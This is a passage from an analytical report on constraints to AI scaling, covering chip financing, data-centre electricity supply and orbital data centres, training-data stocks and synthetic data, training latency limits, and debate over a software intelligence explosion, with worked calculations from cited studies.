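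So far, money doesn't seem to be limiting the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026, which suggests that buyers had money but could not find enough chips.

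The cloud companies have less room to increase spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of five of them was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, and lenders will want to see revenue. If spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year, the stock of chips would still grow for years and new chips would keep improving, but fourfold growth would end. Epoch thinks such growth could continue only if AI began to dramatically speed up the growth of the whole economy.

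## How fast can electricity for AI be supplied, on the ground or in orbit?

To estimate how much power a set of chips needs, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by a factor that accounts for everything else in the data centre. Epoch AI uses a factor of 2.5. With that factor, a million chips rated at 1 kilowatt each need 1 gigawatt (GW) themselves and 2.5 GW in all, about as much as two or three large nuclear reactors produce.

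According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips take about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so the whole facility draws about 2.5 times as much as its chips (1/0.4 = 2.5). The rest of the servers and the network between them roughly double the chips' draw, and cooling and power conversion add another 20–40%.

By this method, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly New York State's peak demand. Business Today (2026) reports a Stanford figure of 29.6 GW, of which the chips themselves use 11.8 GW. The ratio of total power to chip power is again 2.5, so the Stanford figure probably comes from the same calculation and doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Both figures assume every chip is installed and running at full power, so real consumption is lower.

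Power demand grows more slowly than computing capacity because leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the stock of computing capacity grows 2.7-fold in 2026, as sales trends suggest, its power demand grows about 1.9-fold (2.7/1.4), to nearly 60 GW. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled each year while its chips' power demand tripled, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

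### The largest sites and training runs

The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is an Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware in November 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 is second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. Cooling adds about a fifth to the total at New Carlisle. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and about one in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

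In September, Epoch AI found that the record power capacity for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The pace now looks slower, at about one doubling every 13 months since August 2024, when the record was 237 MW. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, but doubling every ten months would require about 3,600 MW by then. Developers still have time to start a larger site, since Epoch AI found that sites take between one and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction starts.

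EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts the power that the largest training runs will need. Its method is a division:

growth in power = growth in computing / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in duration)

A longer run spreads the same work over more days, so it draws less power. With computing growing 4.2-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and duration 1.15-fold, power grows 2.6-fold a year. The largest runs drew about 150 MW in 2025, and at that rate the largest would draw about 11 GW at the start of 2030. Using other plausible growth rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 4–16 GW.

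This is a forecast of demand, made without modelling supply in detail. The upper half of the range exceeds the output of the largest US power plant, about 7 GW. But a training run can be split between sites. Developers have already synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. A local power shortage would therefore make large runs more awkward, but wouldn't set a firm limit on their size.

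The total power demand of all AI is harder to avoid. Training takes about a third of AI's power, and the rest goes to experiments and to running finished models for users. EPRI expected US AI data centres to need more than 50 GW by 2030, while Anthropic wrote in 2025 that they would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks 100 GW by 2030 is possible.

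EPRI's projection started from an estimate of 5 GW in August 2025, which was probably too low. If half of the world's AI chips are in the US, as the projection assumes, the US chips needed 15 GW four months later. If US demand doubled every year from 15 GW, it would pass 100 GW in the autumn of 2028 and equal the capacity of every power plant now in the country by mid-2032. The published forecasts therefore already assume that growth will slow.

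### How long each source of power takes

A grid has to match supply to demand every second, so before connecting a power plant or a large customer, the grid operator simulates the effect on the whole network and decides which lines or substations need upgrading. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains why this process has become so slow. Operators handle requests in order of arrival and charge very little for them, so developers file several requests for one project and see which succeeds. In Texas, data centre connection requests totalled 143.5 GW by October 2025, while the state's record demand was 85.9 GW.

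Developers eventually withdraw most requests to connect power plants to the grid. Each withdrawal can force the grid operator to redo its studies for projects further back in the queue, because the operator had assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. The median wait for a new power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

Other routes avoid the queue but have delays of their own:

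| Source of power | Time before it delivers |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data centre in northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| Transformers | 4–5 years to arrive, up from 2–2.5 |
| Large gas plant, ordered in 2025 | 2030 or later |
| Small gas turbines on site | 1–3 years new, under a year used or rented |
| Gas engines on site | 15–24 months |
| Off-grid solar with batteries and some gas | 2–4 years |
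| Restarted nuclear reactors | By about 2028, but only two or three are available |
| New types of nuclear reactor | Mid-2030s for large amounts |

The figures for the grid, large gas plants and nuclear power come from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Those for on-site gas come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), and the figure for transformer waits comes from NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. *The Rise of AI*, by the National Center for Energy Analytics, gives a similar order, with gas supplying most new power for two to five years and new reactors and long-distance lines following after five to ten.

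Large gas plants are efficient because they use the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, but they take about two years to build even after the equipment arrives. Many small turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground, and a crew can install one in two to four weeks. xAI rented truck-mounted turbines and opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. But turbines can worsen local air quality. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis after xAI installed its turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls. Getting a permit for such emissions can take a year or more.

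A data centre without a grid connection also needs spare generators. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW site with 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 engines run at about 80% of full power, so that if one fails the other running engines can make up its output, and three stay in reserve for maintenance. The owner has to buy 286 MW of engines to get 200 MW of reliable power.

The rate at which gas turbines can be made also limits the whole industry. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of them a year by 2028, and Siemens Energy more than 30 GW a year by 2028–2030. If AI's power demand doubles every year, it will rise by about 120 GW in 2028, more than twice the annual output both companies plan for all their customers. They could build more, since GE shipped over 60 GW in 2001, but that boom ended in a crash, which has left them wary of expanding. Turbine blades are another constraint, because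 only four Western firms make them, from single crystals of nickel alloy, and those firms also supply jet engine makers.

Solar panels are plentiful by comparison. The US can make or import about as many as it can install, and the delays come from permits, construction and grid connections. The main difficulty is running a data centre at night, which requires enough batteries to last until morning. Averaged over a year, panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated power, so a steady 1 GW requires about 4 GW of panels, which cover 120 square kilometres, or twice the area of Manhattan. In December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre that would run mainly on sunlight.

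### Is electricity the main bottleneck?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. The country has added 172 GW of power plants since 2010, but grid operators count only the power a plant is likely to deliver when demand peaks. For the largest US grid, that is 84% of rated power for coal, 78% for gas and 13% for solar. Because solar and wind have replaced coal, total capacity by this measure has stayed flat or fallen. CSIS concludes that the country has essentially no spare capacity and each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply in the same region.

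Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that the US has plenty of spare capacity. Operators build the grid to meet demand on a few extremely hot or cold days, so it can be short of power on those days and still have much of its capacity idle the rest of the time. According to one study it cites, the existing US grid could supply 76 GW to data centres if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, with the cuts spread over about 85 hours when demand is highest. That would cover most of the growth forecast for 2030.

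Part of the dispute is about whether data centres will agree to use less power for a few days a year. Google has agreed to do so in Indiana and Tennessee. But when the operator of the largest US grid proposed a scheme that could make such cuts compulsory, technology companies objected strongly. Epoch AI also admits that nobody has tried this at anything near 100 GW, and the study's figure might be too optimistic.

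Epoch AI also points out that the chips in leading data centres cost about ten times as much as the power. If chips cost $10 billion and power $1 billion, tripling the price of power raises the total from $11 billion to $13 billion, an increase of 18%. A company willing to spend that much on chips would probably pay extra to switch them on sooner.

On-site gas engines can pay for themselves if they let a data centre start three or four months earlier. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the engines cost about $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, or $2.4–2.9 billion per gigawatt of data centre with the spare units in their example. Renting out a gigawatt of AI computing brings in $10–12 billion a year. Fuel is extra, and permanent off-grid power usually costs more than grid power, but many developers plan to connect to the grid later and keep the generators as backup.

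A buyer who pays more can get a turbine sooner, but high prices increase the total supply only if manufacturers build more, and they fear that demand will collapse. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) considers forecasts of AI's power demand wildly uncertain and warns that companies could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and power plants that nobody needs. Latitude Media reports that Fermi, which plans huge gas plants for data centres in Texas, lost a third of its stock market value in one day after a prospective tenant ended a $150 million funding deal. Such cases give turbine makers a reason to expand slowly, which would prolong the shortage if AI keeps growing.

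There was good evidence for a bottleneck by 2026. Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centres planned for 2026 was facing delays or cancellation, and that the main utility in central Ohio had stopped connecting new ones. By the chip count above, US AI needs about 15 GW more in 2026, so losing 6 GW would be serious, although companies can put AI chips in older data centres. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, but some analysts blame poor forecasting by the grid operator.

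Other evidence suggests that companies can get enough electricity to run their chips. The Abilene site grew from 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 to more than 0.8 GW in November. Customers have also offered to pay for new memory production lines, which they probably wouldn't have done if they expected the chips to sit in a warehouse. Rising rental prices for AI chips don't help settle the question, because either a chip shortage or an electricity shortage would make working chips scarce.

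Cheap and plentiful power has not been enough for China to keep up in AI computing capacity. After touring the country's AI centres, the analyst Rui Ma reported that people there consider electricity a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). But China lacks advanced chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

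Epoch AI's prediction that power would delay US data centres by months rather than years fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well. The supply of chips seems to have limited total computing capacity, while the supply of electricity determined where the chips were installed and how much extra their owners paid. The case for electricity as the main limit is stronger for 2028 and later, when a single year's growth in demand would exceed the planned output of the turbine factories.

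### Data centres in orbit

A satellite needs no grid connection. In January 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites to work as data centres. A few days later SpaceX merged with xAI, and the FCC soon opened the plan to public comment (Çelebi, 2026, *SpaceX files FCC plans for a million satellite data center network*). Google had announced a similar idea, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. It would put Google's own AI chips on solar-powered satellites that fly close together and exchange data by laser. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

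Both plans rely on orbits that follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A square metre facing the Sun in these orbits receives about 1,360 watts around the clock, or 33 kilowatt-hours a day. A square metre in a sunny part of the US receives about 5 kilowatt-hours a day, so a panel in orbit can produce six or seven times as much electricity. It also needs hardly any batteries, because the sunlight is almost constant. Generating 1 GW takes about 3.3 square kilometres of panels that convert 22% of the light.

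However, solar panels are a small part of the cost of a data centre. If chips cost ten times as much as power, even free electricity would save only about 9% of the combined bill. Orbital data centres would also need chips from the same few factories. The main attraction of orbit is avoiding the queue for power, so its value depends on how long the queues on Earth last.

Cooling is the most common objection, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it, under the same law that limits how fast anyone could dismantle Mercury. The area A of a flat radiator that gives off power P from both sides is

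A = P / (2εσT⁴)

where ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect one, typically about 0.9, and T and σ are as in the Mercury calculation. At 300 kelvin (27°C), each square metre of radiator gives off about 830 watts, so 1 GW needs about 1.2 square kilometres. At 350 kelvin it needs only 0.65, but then the chips have to run hotter too.

The formula leaves out any heat that the radiator absorbs. Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun avoids most of the sunlight, but it can still absorb infrared from the Earth. If one side faced the Earth, the radiator area needed at 300 kelvin would grow to about 1.5 square kilometres, still less than half the area of the solar panels. Cooling in orbit is therefore possible, but the total weight is a harder question.

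According to the data-centre company Introl, SpaceX says that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 GW of computing annually. That allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Each kilowatt needs about 3.3 square metres of solar panel and 1.2 of radiator. If the panels weighed 1 kilogram per square metre and the radiators 3, both light by the standards of existing spacecraft, they would take 7 of the 10 kilograms. That would leave 3 kilograms for the chips, structure, engines, lasers and shielding. One of Nvidia's current server racks alone weighs about 11 kilograms per kilowatt. A satellite could do without much of the rack's steel, but the target is still very ambitious.

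A million tonnes a year would take 10,000 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, or 27 a day. All the world's rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year, so capacity would have to double eight or nine times. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, publicly rejected the plan, according to a reader's comment on IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*, but he isn't neutral, because Amazon competes with SpaceX in satellites. SpaceX has given no schedule or cost. Particle.news' *SpaceX Files FCC Plan* reports that the company also asked the FCC to waive the usual rule that half the satellites must be in orbit within six years and all within nine.

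Google expects orbital computing to become competitive if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, which it thinks could happen by the mid-2030s. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launch would then cost $2,000 per kilowatt, about the same as gas engines on the ground. At $1,500 per kilogram, closer to today's prices, launch would cost $15 billion per gigawatt, half the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses as a rough price for a whole data centre on Earth. If Google is right about the date, orbital computing will come too late to relieve a power shortage in 2028.

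The satellites also wear out. SpaceX expects them to have little operating or maintenance cost, but that is partly because nobody would repair them. If each one lasts five years, a fleet of a million needs 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day. Launching 100 GW a year would then build up a fleet of 500 GW, after which launches would only replace worn-out satellites. Data centres on Earth replace their chips about as often, but they keep the building, the cooling system and the power supply. Radiation may be less of a problem than critics feared. Google tested its chips in a proton beam and found they could withstand more than the dose expected in five years.

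The Nation Thailand's *SpaceX seeks FCC nod* (2026) notes that scientists worry about collisions and about satellites spoiling the view of telescopes. About 16,900 satellites were in orbit when SpaceX applied, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). Adding a million would multiply the number of satellites by about 60, and the number of pairs that could collide if none of them steered by about 3,600. Working satellites would steer to avoid collisions, but broken ones could not. SpaceX may intend to launch far fewer than a million, since satellite operators often apply for more than they plan to use.

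Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX describes the constellation as a first step towards a civilisation that can use all of the Sun's power. Reaching that level from 100 GW would take about 50 doublings.

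## Will AI run short of data or of time to train?

More chips and electricity would do little for AI developers who had run out of training data. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word, on average about 0.8 words) in text that people wrote. People built up the stock of this text over decades, and developers use it at a growing rate. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from this text, grows fourfold each year.

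Training doesn't use up text the way a smelter uses up ore, so developers can train on the same text again. They can also use models to write more text.

The usual rule is that a model should train on about 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so a run of C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens. If computing grows fourfold, the text needed only doubles. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens.

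### Measuring the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of the stock and revised it in 2024. The revised version has three steps:

1. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, the median is 510 trillion and the range 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
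2. Only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on.
3. Training on the same text several times makes it worth three to five times as much.

The last two corrections nearly cancel out, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The paper's median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

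As with Meadows's oil field, a larger stock of data would delay the shortage only briefly. Doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months. Adding private messages and closed social networks would delay it by about a year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues, and would gravely violate users' privacy.

The forecast has changed since 2022, when it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026 (Fortune, 2024). Researchers then found that well-filtered web pages could train better models than carefully chosen collections, and that they could reuse text more than they had thought. Mining forecasts go wrong in the same way when engineers learn to use poorer ore.

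The 2028 date has not arrived, and many leading developers do not publish the size of their datasets. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* found that known datasets had been growing slightly faster than before, at 2.7-fold a year, and still projected that leading models could use up public human text before 2030. By the 20-token rule, the 2030 training run would need about 2.7 times the effective stock of text, so methods that made the text three times as useful would meet that need. But the need would then double every year for as long as computing grew fourfold a year.

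### Using the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to repeat the text already used. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) restates a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but that the gains fall quickly after that. With many more repeats, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

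Kim and colleagues studied how far developers could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. Using 200 million tokens, they strengthened a standard penalty on large parameters, which discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Ordinary training, even with the number of passes through the data tuned, would have needed about five times as much text to match the result. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

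Another method hides random words in the training text, so the model cannot rely on remembering exact passages. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding this to the stronger penalty helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text harms larger models more, which is a bad sign for developers who plan to keep making models bigger.

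These experiments used tens of thousands of times less text than leading models do. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that the gain persists with more text, but nobody has published a test at full scale. Even if it persists, making the stock of text five times as useful covers only a little over two years of annual doubling, so better methods would have to keep arriving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument that they will, because most past progress in training methods has in effect made data go further.

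### Text written by models

The supply of text written by models could grow along with computing. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. For the smaller datasets that shape how a trained model answers, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) budgeted $13,000 for 10,000 human-made examples and estimated that each cost orders of magnitude more than a synthetic one.

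The harder question is whether a model can learn anything new from text generated by models. If each generation of models trains only on the output of the last, rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear and the text becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces this effect.

Developers now routinely have models rewrite human documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether this can replace new text. They used only 5 billion tokens of web text. Their rewriting model was no larger than the model being trained and had learned from the same text, so it could not add outside knowledge, and any gain had to come from using the text better. Adding rewrites beat human text alone at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters.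 With human text alone, the largest model got worse after three passes through the text.

In a second experiment, human text was plentiful and an outside model did the rewriting. The best share of rewrites in the training mixture rose with compute, from under 10% to 32% for general text and to 100% for mathematics and code. The new model beat its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so a model can surpass the one that rewrites its training text. However, the rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, and probably passed on some of what it had learned. For general text, the fitted curve levels off at about a third, which suggests that human text would still make up most of the mixture where developers have enough of it.

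Other recent results support the same conclusion. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) made human text worth up to 5.2 times as much as repeating it did. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that small models trained entirely on synthetic text match or trail models trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens. That comparison doesn't count the text used to train the models that generated the synthetic data. All of these experiments are small by the standards of leading developers. The largest run by Roberts and colleagues took 10²² operations, 2,000 times fewer than GPT-4.

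Good synthetic text also takes computing to write. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that letting a model reason at length before it writes would produce text good enough to train a successor with ten times the compute, but that writing the text would take about as much computing as the training itself. Developers would then need twice as much computing in total. If computing grows fourfold a year, that would cause a one-time delay of six months without slowing growth afterwards. Epoch called its estimate very speculative.

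### Answers that a computer can check

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A programmer can write tests for a piece of code, and a computer can check a numerical answer or a formal proof. The model can then learn from solutions that no person wrote.

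Generating data for reinforcement learning needs very little human text. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens for reinforcement learning, or tens of thousands for each human token.

The supply of good problems can still run short. A model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails, so a stronger model needs harder ones. Epoch expects difficult problems with easily checked answers to become especially valuable, along with specialist knowledge that models cannot produce themselves.

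When no program can check an answer, another model can judge it. This extends the method to essays or research plans, but if the judge makes mistakes, generating and grading more attempts eventually stops improving the data. A judge also cannot determine whether a new drug works by reading an essay about it.

### Data that takes time to collect

Some data can come only from experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a database of structures that laboratories had measured one by one. Epoch AI expects that AI will need similar databases for other kinds of molecules. Drug trials take years, so the drugs that could win approval by 2030 were already in development in 2025.

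Raw data about the physical world is plentiful, at least by volume. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps 10 trillion images. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the text. Films of people working may help a robot, but they do not record how hard a hand pressed or what would have happened if it had pressed harder. A robot that learns this by trying collects one hour of experience per hour, so the supply of such experience can grow only as fast as the number of robots.

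The time each result takes to arrive can limit AI's progress, even when data is plentiful. Suppose a software test takes a minute and a biology experiment takes a month. In a year, a model could try something and learn from the result about 500,000 times in software, but only 12 times in biology. A thousand laboratories would produce 12,000 results, but the model would still have only 12 chances to use one round of results to plan the next. Better simulations or better choices of experiment could reduce the number of rounds needed. Otherwise, AI will improve much faster in mathematics and programming than in fields that depend on slow experiments.

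### The latency limit

Training also runs in steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the computer uses the result to adjust the model's parameters. Within a step, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order and then back again. More chips can share the work of one layer, but they cannot start on a layer until the previous one has finished, and signals take time to travel between chips.

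Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated the largest run that these delays allow. With their assumptions, the calculation goes like this:

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers has to do 400 large multiplications one after another in each step, 200 forwards and 200 back.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time for chips to exchange results. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
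3. About 2.2 billion steps fit into three months.
4. At 4 million tokens per step, the model trains on nearly 9 quadrillion tokens.
5. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 440 trillion parameters and the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

The paper rounds this to 10³¹ and warns that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. A run of that size would be about 50 times larger than the one projected for 2030, and fourfold annual growth would close the gap in under three years. It would also need more than 20 times the effective stock of human text, so developers would run short of data well before they reached the latency limit.

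Chips would become less efficient before training runs reached the latency limit. With ordinary connections between servers, they start to spend much of their time waiting for data in runs of around 10²⁸ operations. Developers can still train faster at that scale by adding chips, though each one contributes less. At the latency limit, extra chips do not help.

Epoch AI's 2024 range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² rests on different assumptions. Epoch AI allows nine months for training and starts from batches of 60 million tokens, but assumes much longer delays per layer because signals have to pass between many servers. These differences partly offset each other, so the similar result is weaker confirmation than it seems.

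Batch size matters most. Doubling it allows twice as many tokens in the same time and therefore a model twice as large, which makes the maximum run four times larger. But once a batch is large enough to show clearly which way to adjust the parameters, more examples add little. Better models seem to benefit from larger batches, because their remaining errors are subtler, but researchers disagree about how quickly the useful size grows. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic case, the limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and such a run would use more energy than the world does in a year. Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise the limit, as would faster connections. Cutting the delay tenfold would raise it a hundredfold.

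This limit largely doesn't apply to writing synthetic text, because thousands of copies of a model can write different documents at the same time in different data centres. It still partly applies to reinforcement learning, where many copies can attempt a problem at once, but each has to write its answer token by token before a program can grade it.

Developers could also train each model for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but judges that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months around 2027. If training compute is growing fourfold a year and runs stop getting longer, growth will fall to about 2.9-fold a year unless developers add chips faster than before.

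## Can better software speed up AI without more chips?

The number of chips limits how many operations AI developers can perform, but better software lets them achieve more with each one. They can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, or run more copies of it on the same chips. Useful capacity is therefore the computing power of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software efficiency is the main challenge to physical accounting for AI, because improving it requires no ore, factory or power line, and a developer can install an improvement on every chip at once.

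According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing used for leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Together, these trends increase "effective compute", the computing that older methods would need to produce the same result, more than tenfold a year. If a developer stopped buying chips, its effective compute would still roughly triple each year, as long as its researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate.

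If AI systems did the research that makes AI software more efficient, each improvement would let more of them run on the same chips, and they could then find further improvements. The term *software intelligence explosion* refers to AI progress that accelerates because of this loop while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, three years of software progress at the current rate would increase the number of AI workers running on the same chips from 10 million to 270 million.

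### When does the loop speed up?

Ideas tend to get harder to find because researchers make the easy improvements first. The feedback loop, in which better software supports more AI researchers, speeds up only if their number grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. 80,000 Hours describes this condition as whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the software.

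Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, software that is twice as good allows twice as many AI researchers, and they never duplicate each other's work. Suppose also that the first doubling of software quality takes a year. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes a year. If r is 2, the second doubling takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. If r is 0.5, the second takes two years and the third takes four, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

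Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.9 from language models, and most of the ranges around them include 1. It also lists a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson (2025), who argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

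According to 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated in March 2025 that automated research would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year. A few weeks later, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave a 10–40% chance to an extreme case in which effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If software progress tripled effective compute each year, 100,000-fold growth would take ten and a half years.

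### Experiments need chips

The strongest objection is that AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that show what works. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that used to serve a thousand people can plan each experiment more carefully, but they can't run a thousand times as many. Experiments already take most of the computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

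How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a formula in which output depends on compute C and research labour L. With equal weights and an elasticity of σ, it is

output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Set C, L and output to 1 today. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and ten times as much labour on the same chips gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the output. Other elasticities give very different results:

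| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise output past a fixed ceiling. Epoch AI cited a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were like manufacturing, unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about five times faster. Davidson's extreme case would then be impossible, because it requires progress to average more than ten times its present speed for a year. Reaching that speed would take about 1,000 times as much research labour at an elasticity of 0.83, and about 100 times as much at 1, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

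Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He argues that the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. He adds that they account for extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times.

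He also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that better software reduces the computing each one needs. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that software progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips.

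That is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection. But the leading developers have more than doubled their staff each year recently, which may have hidden a slowdown. Davidson's view that unlimited AI labour could speed up progress at least tenfold comes from talking to researchers and thinking through possible savings, not from measurements.

The equal weights in the formula are also a guess. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives compute a weight of about two thirds and uses an elasticity of 1. Doubling the number of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips then raises research output by only 26%, and r has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. This weighting cuts the effective return on research about threefold, to below 1, so the loop could die out even at an elasticity of 1, which Davidson treats as the case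 without a hard bottleneck.

### Evidence from four AI developers

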